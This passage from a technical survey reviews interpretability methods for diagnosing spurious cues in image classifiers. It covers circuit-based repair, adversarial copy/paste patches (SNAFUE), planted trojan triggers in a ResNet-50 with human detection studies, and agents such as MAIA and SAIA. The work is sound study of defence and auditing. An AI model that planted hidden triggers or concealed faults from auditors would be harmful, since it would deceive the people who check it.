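Rarity is also a doubtful sign that a cue is spurious. Few freight cars are tankers, so a feature for a tanker's rounded body could have a strong weight but rarely fire, and the rule would flag it even though a tanker is a freight car. The rule could also miss a spurious cue. Rails appear with freight cars in almost any collection of photographs, so if the model relied on them, the rule would class them as causal, even though the model might then label an empty stretch of track "freight car".

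Chen and colleagues illustrate the discovery on two classes, freight car and hummingbird. In a supervised vision transformer, the flagged features included graffiti and bird feeders, as in the earlier search. Both cues were already known, and the study doesn't report how many flagged features in other classes are false alarms. People still have to look at a flagged feature to find out what it represents.

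### Birds on the wrong background

For the repair, Chen and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset with a deliberate spurious correlation. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes it as cut-out birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, while the test set is more balanced. A model that relies only on the background does well in training but misclassifies a duck in a forest.

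Chen and colleagues trained a linear probe on CLIP's final output to separate the two kinds of bird. They extracted one circuit from the training images with water backgrounds and another from those with land backgrounds. They assumed that features in both circuits describe birds and that features in only one describe the background, so they ablated the background features by setting them to their average values. For example, if the water circuit contained beak, wing and waves, and the land circuit contained beak, wing and bamboo, they would ablate waves and bamboo.

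| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| SpLiCE | 97% | 60% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99% | 53% |
| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder | 97% | 56% |
| Random features | 100% | 22% |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 95% | 71% |

SpLiCE, the next-best method, expresses CLIP's final output as a mixture of concepts, and a person chose which to remove, such as "bamboo" and "forest". The transcoder did 11 points better, and its features were chosen automatically. The two autoencoder rows use the same selection rule and dictionary size as the transcoder, so transcoder features seem to suit this repair better.

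The random control ablated the same number of features, drawn from those that were highly active. This made the model answer "landbird" almost every time, so ablation can shift the balance between the two answers without helping the model tell the birds apart. The transcoder's result could include a shift towards "waterbird", since it gained 23 points on waterbirds and lost 3 on landbirds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) identifies waterbirds on land and landbirds on water as the minority groups in the training set. A bias towards "waterbird" would lower the score on landbirds on water, but Chen and colleagues report only the two groups on land.

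The selection rule can also discard features the model should use. Most water backgrounds in the training set are behind waterbirds, so a feature for webbed feet might appear only in the water circuit. The rule would then discard it as background.

Methods without circuits also do well on this dataset. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025), replacing everything outside the foreground with the image's average colour raised accuracy on the worst group from 70.5% to 78.1% without changing the model's weights. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports over 90% on the worst group after additional training, even when every bird in the training set had the matching background. These studies use different models and set-ups, so the figures don't rank the methods precisely. But someone who only wants a better bird classifier has little reason to start with a circuit.

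### Removing patches one at a time

A vision transformer accepts a sequence of any length, which makes it possible to delete a patch instead of painting over it. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, do this for each of the 196 patches in turn and record how much the model's confidence in the correct class falls. They compare the largest fall outside the box that annotators drew around the object with the largest fall inside it:

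M-TSI = largest fall outside the box / largest fall inside the box

If removing one background patch lowers the confidence by 0.05 and removing any single object patch lowers it by at most 0.02, the score is 2.5. A score above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

The test takes 197 passes through the model per photograph and requires no extra network. Across 26,317 ImageNet photographs that all three models classified correctly, the average score was 0.64 for a supervised vision transformer, 0.68 for one trained to fill in missing patches, and 0.35 for DINO. The three have the same architecture, so the training method evidently affects how much a model uses the surroundings. High scores also revealed watermarks. In mammograms, some predictions depended on areas outside the breast, such as chest fat.

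However, the method would probably fail for the freight car. The graffiti is on the side of the car, inside the box, so the score would count it as part of the object. It also covers many patches, so deleting one leaves the rest in place. At best, the method would produce a map of influential places, and an engineer would have to guess whether the paint, the panels or the edge of a door mattered.

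### Auditing components by name

SemanticLens deals with the content of a cue instead of its position. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collect the image regions that most excite a neuron, encode them with a CLIP-like model and average the vectors. They can then compare the neuron with a written list of concepts:

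alignment = highest value of [similarity to a listed concept − similarity to an empty prompt]

The user writes one list of valid concepts for a class and another of spurious ones. For "ox", the valid list includes curved horns and a wide muzzle, and the spurious list includes palm trees and carts. A separate calculation estimates how much each neuron matters for the class. A person inspects the neurons that matter but match neither list.

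The audited ImageNet classifier used neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people when recognising oxen. Its "ox" score separated images of real oxen from generated images with only one of these cues, with an AUC above 0.98. When the generated images contained all three cues but no ox, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the top five predictions for over half of them. An audit that tests cues one at a time could therefore underestimate their combined effect. Dreyer and colleagues checked 26 further classes and found spurious or background concepts in every one, including snow for shovels.

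They also tried to repair a melanoma detector that relied on irrelevant things such as rulers, sticking plasters and reddish skin. Pruning 40 of the 512 neurons in the last layer before the output slightly improved accuracy on clean images, but adding a red tint still cut accuracy on harmless lesions by more than 20%. Only retraining the model on images with such artefacts pasted on at random made it much less sensitive to them.

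Pruning removed the neurons whose names matched the artefacts, but the remaining neurons evidently carried enough of the same information for the model to keep relying on the artefacts. Any repair that works by deleting parts could fail in the same way.

### Whether the connections earn their cost

Both circuit repairs use connections only to choose which features to ablate. Neither cuts the connection from graffiti to "freight car" while leaving graffiti available to other classes, an edit that requires knowing the circuit's connections and not just its features. The published gains therefore provide little evidence about the value of the connections themselves.

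A simpler method might have chosen the same features. One could show the model painted walls, find the layer-9 feature that fires most strongly, and ablate it. For Waterbirds, one could rank the transcoder's features by how differently they fire on land and water backgrounds. If these choices worked equally well, the benefit would come from having cleanly separated features, and the graph would be unnecessary. The random control for Waterbirds shows only that the choice of features matters, not that the graph is needed to choose them.

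Some evidence supports using the connections. In the test described earlier, ablating features chosen by both weight and co-occurrence reduced CLIP's accuracy far more than ablating features chosen by either alone. This shows that the weights contain information that co-occurrence counts would miss, although the test measured damage to the model rather than repair.

SemanticLens, which can also graph how neurons feed into one another, gives a more concrete example. One neuron that mattered for "ox" looked like a detector for long fur. Its inputs included a grass concept from the layer below, so Dreyer and colleagues concluded that it encodes long-furred animals on green grass. An auditor who had only the neuron's name would have listed it as valid. The connection showed that a feature that seemed valid included a shortcut, and finding such shortcuts may be the best reason to trace circuits.

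Both methods require hours of preparation. Finding a circuit takes a few seconds per photograph once the autoencoders are trained, but training each one took 12 to 14 hours on a single graphics card. The search by Neuhaus and colleagues took 13 hours of a researcher's attention for all 1,000 classes, and the resulting list works for other ImageNet models. For known cues in a standard classifier, SpuFix takes less work and is slightly more effective. A circuit makes more sense when an engineer has one puzzling error and no large collection of training photographs to compare it with.

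### Who decides that a cue is spurious

In these studies, people decide whether a model should use a cue, because no calculation in the studies can settle it. Neuhaus and colleagues had two people judge by looking at images. Kang and colleagues rely on whoever drew the boxes, and Dreyer and colleagues on whoever writes the lists. The makers of the Waterbirds dataset decided when they defined the bird as the answer and the background as a distraction.

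Automation can hide this judgement. Chen and colleagues replace it with a rule about frequency, which would flag the tanker and accept the rails. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes a repair for Waterbirds that uses a language model to make the judgement. The researchers split the weights of CLIP's last four layers into 4,096 components and described each one with five concepts. GPT-5-mini rated from 1 to 5 how closely each description related to background or location, and the researchers removed every component that scored 3 or more. This saves a lot of reading, but a person still chose the cut-off and the words "background" and "location".

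The same feature can be legitimate for one class and spurious for another. Wheels, for example, are better evidence for a freight car than for an ox. Context can also be useful when the object is hard to see. Kang and colleagues found some of their highest scores for ping-pong balls and ice-hockey pucks, which may occupy a single patch, leaving the model little evidence besides the players and the setting.

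Neuhaus and colleagues' definition of harm is the easiest to test, because one can show the model the cue without the object and check its prediction. Even then, the repair may lower the model's score on the standard benchmark. SpuFix lowered the accuracy of the model used for the search by 0.6 points, partly because some test photographs labelled "puck" or "balance beam" no longer show the object after cropping, and the original model had classified them correctly by recognising the surroundings.

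## Predicting failures before they are observed

Most of the wrong cues in the previous section were already known or suspected when researchers looked for them in a circuit. Finding a fault that nobody has reported is harder. Researchers identify which features raise a class's score, design an unusual image that should fool the model, and test the model on it. The test is essential because a feature can appear to support a class while later layers cancel its effect.

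### A baseball that turns a whale into a shark

The best-known early predictions come from Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. An activation atlas is a map of what one layer represents. To make one for InceptionV1, the researchers showed the model a million ImageNet photographs and recorded how strongly the layer's neurons fired at one random position in each. They arranged the results on a plane with similar ones close together, divided the plane into a grid, and generated a picture of the average activity in each cell. They also estimated how much each cell supports each class by multiplying each neuron's activation by the rate at which the class score changes with it.

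An atlas can also compare two classes. In a comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side looked like the stitching on a baseball. The model seemed to use the same detector for red stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a photograph of a whale should make the model more likely to classify it as a shark. Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the model's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

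In another comparison, the model told woks from frying pans partly by the noodles. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports that adding noodles to the corner of a picture fools the model 45% of the time. Someone could have found this cue by looking through the training photographs, which probably show more noodles in woks than in frying pans. But searching photographs of sharks for suspicious objects would not have suggested a baseball, because they presumably contain none.

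In a larger test, Carter and colleagues tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class about 40% of the time, or half the time when they used the best corner and size for each photograph. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the real patches weren't working just by hiding the object.

These rates measure how well the chosen patches worked, not how often predictions from an atlas come true. Carter and colleagues tested only one model. They say that some comparisons between classes reveal no such patch, but they don't count the predictions that failed.

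### Automating the search

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed the person from the search. In a copy/paste attack, pasting one natural image into another makes the model give a particular wrong answer. Their method, SNAFUE, looks for such images in four steps:

1. Generate ten artificial patches that make the model mistake one class for another.
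2. Record the activity of the last layer before the class scores, both for these patches and for some 265,000 natural images.
3. Keep the 300 natural images whose activity is most similar to that of an artificial patch. Leave out any that already have the target class among their top ten answers.
4. Paste each one into 50 photographs and keep the ten that raise the target's probability most.

Filtering natural images by the model's internal activity reduces the number that need testing. Pasting every image into 50 photographs would take about 13 million passes through the model for each pair of classes, while pasting in only 300 takes 15,000.

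SNAFUE found working patches for all nine copy/paste attacks on ImageNet models that the researchers knew of. They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes, pairing each ImageNet class with the five that the model most often confuses it with. For 963 of the pairs, the best patch worked on at least half of the photographs. For example, a patch showing a cat makes the model classify an envelope as a carton, and one showing a black and white bird makes it classify an image as a killer whale.

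Of all 50,000 patches, 6.9% worked at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of control patches cut from photographs of the target class, so the patches of unrelated objects did surprisingly well.

The search was much less successful with dissimilar classes. Casper and colleagues tried to make the model mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, because a vehicle that overlooks a pedestrian is dangerous. Only one patch in 1,000 caused the intended mistake in at least half of the photographs. SNAFUE therefore works best on classes the model already tends to confuse, which are probably also the ones an engineer would check first.

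### What the predictions used

None of these methods required a circuit in the full sense. The atlas links one layer's features to the class scores, but Carter and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how features combine or which features in one layer match those in another. SNAFUE compares activity in a single layer. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) described individual neurons as logical combinations of concepts and used these descriptions to produce copy/paste examples as well.

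*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) comes closer to using a circuit. Removing a CLIP neuron reveals little because other neurons compensate, so the study traces the neuron's contribution through all the later attention heads to the output. Many neurons supported several unrelated concepts. The researchers used these accidental associations to generate many images that fool CLIP, much as the baseball fooled InceptionV1. The paths run from a neuron through attention to the output, so they don't show how one feature builds on another.

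The global circuit of Chen and colleagues includes connections between features, but the published examples from it involve cues that were already known. The successful predictions so far are therefore better evidence for examining features than for tracing the connections between them.

### Planted faults

Successful predictions don't show which faults researchers missed. To measure this, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults called trojans in a ResNet-50 and tested whether interpretability tools could help people find them. A trojan makes the model give a specific wrong answer whenever a trigger appears.

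| Trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Small pasted picture | Smiley emoji → "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style of the whole image | Elephant skin → "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Ordinary object in the scene | Fork → "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

Accuracy on clean photographs fell by only 2.9 points, so an ordinary test would have given little hint of the trojans.

The researchers first tried 16 heatmap methods on images that contained a pasted trigger. Most were hardly better than a simple edge detector at locating the trigger.

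They then compared nine methods that construct or search for images that reveal a trigger, without using examples of it. Seven came from earlier work and two were new, including SNAFUE. For each method, 100 people used the results to try to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 saw the results of all nine methods together. Guessing would give 12.5%, and with any single method, people chose correctly no more than half the time. People who saw all nine sets of results did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the methods worked in general for style triggers. They also tested CLIP in place of the human judges, and it did worse.

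Visualising neurons inside the model didn't help either. In the last layer before the class scores, Casper and colleagues found the ten neurons that most increased the wrong class's score when amplified, then generated images that activate them. These images were less useful than one generated to raise the class score itself. The researchers suggest that the model recognises a trigger by a pattern across several neurons, and that many of the ten neurons responded to irrelevant things. Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve this problem, but the comparison didn't include them.

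The task was easier than real debugging in some ways. The participants knew there was a trigger and only had to choose from a list, and models tend to learn planted associations especially strongly. SNAFUE may have had a further advantage, because its candidate images included four trojan triggers.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that later entries set a new record on this benchmark, but it was still difficult to help people diagnose trojans reliably. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) compared visualisations of normal and abnormal models. They similarly found that the visualisations exposed severe abnormalities, but often missed subtle ones and failed to identify the images that trigger them.

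### Cues the user does not suspect

Someone inspecting a model usually has no list of possible faults to check. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a model for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner.

Researchers trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, in which a visual cue (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) always went with one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to images it had assigned to other classes made it reassign more than 85% of them to the cue's class. They tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, lists of the most influential training images, and TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept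 that the user names.

Heatmaps and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to test for, but both struggled with the blur. The heatmaps gave no clear warning without an image containing the cue. They also highlighted the tag in models that didn't rely on it.

The team then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The table gives the median ratings for faulty models.

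| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people a little more cautious, but only TCAV led them to reject the faulty models, and only when they knew about the possible cues.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation and argues that some may be able to detect an unknown cue.

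Adebayo and colleagues didn't test circuits. Circuits have a clear advantage over TCAV because an autoencoder learns its features without a list of concepts from the user, so a hospital tag could turn up in a circuit even if nobody had thought of it. But the circuit would have to come from an image with a tag, and somebody would still have to recognise the feature as a problem.

### Agents that run the experiments

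Since 2024, researchers have begun to hand the whole cycle of guessing and testing to AI agents. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent built from GPT-4V, a model that reads text and images. MAIA writes short programs to find the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly, generate new images, edit existing ones, and measure the neuron's response. If a neuron fires for a dog in a bow tie, for example, MAIA can put the bow tie on a child or replace it with a plain shirt.

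The researchers tested MAIA on a classifier of four dog breeds whose training photographs paired each breed with a certain background. MAIA experimented on each of the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer and kept the 22 it judged to respond to a breed regardless of background. A classifier using only these 22 neurons scored 83.7% on photographs with different backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original model and 70.5% for 22 random neurons. A standard statistical method for selecting 22 neurons reached 75.7% with the same unbalanced training data and 86.5% with balanced data, so MAIA achieved most of the benefit of balanced data without using any.

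MAIA was less effective at finding new faults. When the researchers asked it to look for biases in ImageNet classes, it found only broad categories of failure. It also tended to favour evidence for its existing hypothesis. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that a fault it doesn't find may still be there.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, SAIA, that tests its own conclusions. When SAIA reaches a conclusion, another model describes some images that should score high if the conclusion is right and some that should score low. An image generator produces them, and SAIA resumes its experiments if the two groups' scores aren't far enough apart. In one case, SAIA first concluded that a model scored teddy bears higher in educational settings, then found that the highest scores went to bears that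 a child was interacting with.

On 130 models with known cues, SAIA's explanations predicted the models' behaviour better than those of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools. Ten further models each had two cues. In five of them, a high score required both cues, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA found both in four of these five models. In the other five, either cue was enough, and SAIA found both in only one model, probably because it usually stopped after finding the first cue. The MAIA-style agent never found both cues in any of the ten.

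SAIA also found previously undocumented cues in widely used models. CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them, and a version of YOLOv8 for autonomous driving relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. An obvious next step is to test that detector on people crossing elsewhere. SAIA ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so an agent built on a current model may well find more.

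The models in the benchmark may rely on cues other than the planted ones. All 130 models use a detector called Grounding DINO to find the object. *BlueGlass* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in that detector that responds strongly to hands, and it suggests that the detector may sometimes use hands as a shortcut. If it does, an agent that correctly reported this would get no credit, because hands are not the planted cue.

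The tools have become cheaper and more reliable. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA with GPT-4o and got no description for about 30 neurons on the first attempt. The paper also tried open models, but they couldn't write working code for the experiments. By October 2026, *AnyBottle* (2026) was using a MAIA-style agent with models that run locally.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. A small language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws it five times, and the neuron's average response guides the next proposal. One neuron first looked like a detector for pool tables but responded more strongly to weightlifting. On average, about a quarter of the concepts LINE found were missing from the fixed vocabularies that other methods use, so it may help find cues that nobody thought to list. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) also argues that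 researchers should test a neuron's description before relying on it.

*FailSAE* (2026) uses autoencoder features to predict when a vision-language model will fail. Its predictions could help users decide which answers to check, but its training uses failures that have already happened.

SAIA needs only images and scores, so it found the classroom and crosswalk cues without looking inside the models. To add to what such an agent can do, circuit methods have to find faults it would miss. Models in which either of two cues is enough to produce the prediction would be a good first test. A feature circuit traced from an image with both cues could show both at once, although a search that prunes connections one at a time might discard one as redundant. The SAIA benchmark can't test this, because its models combine two ready-made detectors by a fixed rule and so contain no learned circuit for the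 planted cue.

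## Whether a circuit explains the model's mistakes

Most tests of a circuit measure how well the model performs when only the circuit is intact. A circuit used for debugging also has to reproduce the model's mistakes. If the full model labels a painted wall "freight car" and the circuit labels it "stone wall", the cause of the mistake lies outside the circuit, even if the circuit recognises real freight cars well.

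Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits explain language models' mistakes in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. Many of the circuits reproduced nearly all of the model's correct answers but not most of its errors.

### Counting right and wrong answers separately

The main task is indirect object identification, which means naming the recipient in a sentence. After "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model should continue with "Sara". The researchers count the higher-scoring of the two names as the model's choice. GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test prompts.

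They then measure how often the circuit makes the same choice as the model, separately for the two kinds of prompt:

A_ok = share of the model's correct answers that the circuit also gives

A_err = share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gives

gap = A_ok − A_err

A mistake by the model counts towards A_err only if the circuit gives the same wrong answer. The table shows the results with everything outside the circuit set to its average value.

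| Circuit | Size | A_ok | A_err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

An overall average would hide the circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors. The model is wrong on fewer than 1% of prompts, so the hand-found circuit can miss these errors and still agree with it on about 98.8% of all prompts. Its faithfulness, the share of the model's score that it preserves, is also high, at 0.956. There are only two names to choose from, so the circuit gives the right answer whenever it fails to reproduce an error, and it is better at the task than the model.

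All three automatic methods in the table search for a circuit that matches the model's full output, right or wrong, so the gap probably doesn't come from rewarding correct answers. The rarity of errors during the search is a more plausible cause, and it explains part of the gap. When Zhang and colleagues gave the errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search, A_err rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but A_ok fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

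The gap also appears where errors are common, so rarity can't fully explain it. In one search, Gemma-2 2B, a larger language model, got 38.4% of the science questions wrong. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

The gap did not appear in a task about completing a program's documentation, where an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of a small model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. The choice of replacement values also matters. When the researchers took them from other prompts instead of using averages, the hand-found circuit for naming the recipient reproduced 40.6% of errors, but A_ok fell to 91.2%.

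### Errors that were close calls

A circuit may reproduce the model's errors less often than its correct answers even if it leaves out nothing specific to the errors. The errors may be mostly near-ties, which any approximation would tend to change. If the model scores "Courtney" at 11.1 and "Sara" at 11.0, removing almost anything could reverse the order. A correct answer with scores of 15 and 11 would be much less likely to change.

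To control for this, Zhang and colleagues measured the margin between the model's two highest-scoring answers. They paired each error with a correct answer whose margin was within 0.1 of the error's, then compared agreement within these pairs.

For some tasks, the gap between correct answers and errors disappeared when the decisions compared were equally close. On a set of science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama-3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of the errors. When the correct answers were limited to those with margins matching the errors, it reproduced only 46.7% of them, slightly less than its rate for the errors.

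The gap remained on the recipient task. The hand-found circuit reproduced 94.9% of the matched correct answers but 14.8% of the matched errors. The gap was smaller for the EAP-IG circuit, which reproduced 81.9% of the matched correct answers and 42.4% of the matched errors. These circuits evidently leave out something that pushes the model towards the wrong name.

### Restoring the missing heads

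The researchers then searched for what the hand-found circuit had left out. The circuit specifies the positions in the sentence where each of its heads is active. The search added further pairs of heads and positions, rewarding additions that reproduced more errors and penalising those that lost too many correct answers. It ended with 63 additions to the original 26.

On 26,000 new prompts, the model made 225 errors. The original circuit reproduced 32 of these (14.2%) and the extended circuit reproduced 169 (75.1%). However, the share of the model's correct answers that the circuit reproduced fell from 99.34% to 98.93% with the extension, a loss of 106 answers. In a further check on 5,200 prompts, this share fell by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5 points the researchers had planned to allow.

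Because the extended circuit is more than three times as large, one control tested whether any additions would have helped. Random additions with the same structure helped somewhat, raising A_err to between 17.3% and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%, but the chosen heads did far better. Another control added a constant to the score of the repeated name, making the circuit choose it more often. With the constant set so that A_ok was about the same as for the extended circuit, this control reproduced only 20.4% of the errors.

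The missing heads also help explain some of the errors. In the original circuit, certain heads suppress the repeated name so that later heads copy the other one. The restored heads bring in information about the object, such as "bone", which changes how this suppression works. With the changed suppression signal transferred into it, the original circuit made the model's mistake on 120 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

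They also replaced what the restored heads read from the object's position with what the heads would have read if the object had been "snack". This corrected 107 of the 137 errors. So in many of these sentences, the object being given affects whom the model names as the recipient, which could not be seen from the original circuit. The experiment doesn't show which property of the word is responsible.

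This is a detailed study of one circuit in a small, old model, and the search needed several hundred known errors. Zhang and colleagues call error agreement a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation. Adding a constant to the output can also raise error agreement without explaining the model's mistakes.

### What an error test would look like in vision

The vision circuits described so far have not had to explain the model's mistakes. Vi-CD, the pruning method of Żukowska and colleagues, defines a class circuit using only images that the model classifies correctly. A circuit for "zebra" therefore shows what is enough to recognise a zebra in photographs where the model succeeds. It may not explain why the model misses other zebras or mistakes a striped sofa for one.

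The circuits for typographic attacks are a partial exception. They were found using images with misleading words, and steering them changes the model's wrong answers. But the researchers caused these errors themselves, so they already knew the cause.

*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) examines a vision model's ordinary errors, but without using circuits. It took 145 photographs that a ResNet18 had misclassified and CLIP had classified correctly. Using CLIP as a reference, it attributed 61 errors to the layers that encode the image and 84 to the final classification stage. This narrows down where to look, but it doesn't test whether any proposed mechanism produces the errors.

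A proper test could use walls that the model labels "freight car" and walls that it labels correctly. The circuit must be able to output either label, so one would merge the circuits for "stone wall" and "freight car", as Żukowska and colleagues did for other pairs of classes. If the merged circuit mislabels the same walls as the model, it probably contains the cause of the mistakes. The correctly labelled walls serve as a control, because a circuit that always outputs "freight car" would reproduce every error.

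### Redundancy in the model or noise in the method

A circuit is also a doubtful explanation if a second search finds a different one. Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times for each class, with a different sample of 128 photographs each time. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index:

J = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one

The index was typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of 200 connections each have an index of 0.6 if they share 150 connections. About a third of the connections (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. Connections from attention heads were the least stable, and most appeared in fewer than half of the runs.

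Żukowska and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, meaning that the model has several partly overlapping routes to the same answer and each search finds one of them. That is plausible, since Vi-CD keeps only one of two interchangeable connections.

But the same figures could come from noise alone. Suppose that 100 connections appear in every circuit, and another 200 are so close to the threshold that each appears half the time, depending on the photographs. The circuits then have 200 connections on average. Two circuits share the 100 stable connections and about 50 of the others, and about 250 connections appear in at least one of the two, so J = 150/250 = 0.6. A third of all the connections appear in every run. These figures are close to what Żukowska and colleagues found, even though nothing in the example is redundant.

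Their own results also suggest that noise is a cause. They repeated the search with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 photographs, and the overlap between the circuits rose with each increase. If the circuits differed only because the model has several equally good routes, more photographs should not increase the overlap. Both explanations could be partly right. Redundancy could produce routes that score almost equally, and the sample of photographs could determine which one the search selects.

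An experiment could test whether the connections that differ between the two circuits are redundant or just noise. It would switch off the connections found only in the first circuit and those found only in the second, first separately and then together, in the full model. Switching off one group should do little harm in either case. Switching off both should do a lot of harm if the groups are redundant, but little if they are noise. Żukowska and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

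Research on language models shows how noise can affect which connections are included in a circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small on individual prompts from the recipient task. They found that a connection's effect varied widely from one prompt to the next. Gradient methods such as EAP-IG add estimation errors to this variation. Connections are then kept or dropped by comparing their average effects with a threshold, so small differences in the average can change which ones are kept.

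Méloux and colleagues repeated the circuit search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, drawing examples at random with replacement. They also paraphrased prompts and varied settings such as the replacement values and the averaging method. Nearly all of these changes produced substantially different circuits. The researchers recommend that anyone who publishes a circuit should resample the data and report how much the circuit changes. This would at least show engineers which connections are safe to build a repair on, since a connection that appears in 20 out of 20 runs is a much better target than one that appears in 8.

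### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, build the resampling into the search and keep only the parts that survive it. Their method can be wrapped around any existing search. For image classifiers, they use a simple one that ranks the neurons in each layer by their relevance to a class and keeps the top fraction. The procedure is:

1. Start with 50 photographs of the class. Delete each one with a probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20.
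2. Find a circuit using the photographs that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, with new random deletions each time.
4. Keep a neuron if it is in more than 95% of the circuits, and reject it if it is missing from more than 95%. Otherwise, abstain.

The certified circuit contains only the neurons that pass the test for keeping. Here is an invented example for the class "digital watch":

| Neuron responds to | Circuits that include it | Decision |
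|---|---|---|
| Watch faces | 990 of 1,000 | Keep |
| Wrists | 700 of 1,000 | Abstain |
| Feathers | 5 of 1,000 | Reject |

An ordinary search on all 50 photographs would probably include the wrist neuron. For the real "digital watch" circuit, the neurons the method abstained on responded mainly to hands and wrists.

The method also guarantees that its decisions will stay the same after a limited number of changes to the set of photographs. Suppose 95% of runs include a particular neuron, and someone replaces one photograph. In 60% of runs that photograph had been deleted anyway, so the result is the same. At worst, the other 40% all switch from including the neuron to leaving it out, and the share that include it falls to 55%, still a majority. With two replacements, only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of runs are certain to be unaffected, and the share could fall to 31%, so the guarantee covers only one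 change.

In general, with threshold τ and deletion probability p, the number of changes it covers is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this gives 0.598 / 0.511 = 1.17, so r = 1. For p = 0.99, it gives 0.598 / 0.01005 = 59.5, so r = 59. But deleting 99% of 50 photographs usually leaves one or none, and the circuits got worse. With 1,000 photographs per class, about 10 remain, and the circuits at r = 59 were more accurate than those from the ordinary search.

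*Certified Circuits* slightly overstates its guarantee. It says that a certified decision stays the same after the change, but the proof shows only that the majority stays the same. A neuron whose majority share fell to 55% would no longer pass the 95% threshold, so rerunning the whole procedure could lead to an abstention.

Anani and colleagues tested the circuits on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on several image collections that differ from them. The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-101 and the size of each circuit as a share of the neurons.

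| Photographs | Full model | Ordinary circuit (size) | Certified circuit (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| Unusual contexts, poses and weather (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| Blurred (ImageNet-C) | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| Chosen because they fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |

The certified circuits are smaller and more accurate than the ordinary ones. They also outperform circuits made of the neurons that appeared in more than half of the 1,000 runs, so the strict threshold improves on simple averaging. On a vision transformer, however, accuracy rose by at most about two points.

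These accuracies should be read cautiously because the researchers test the circuit for a class only on photographs of that class. A crocodile circuit that predicted "crocodile" for every photograph would score 100%. For each row, they also report the circuit size that did best on those photographs. The ImageNet row also uses the same photographs they used to find the circuits.

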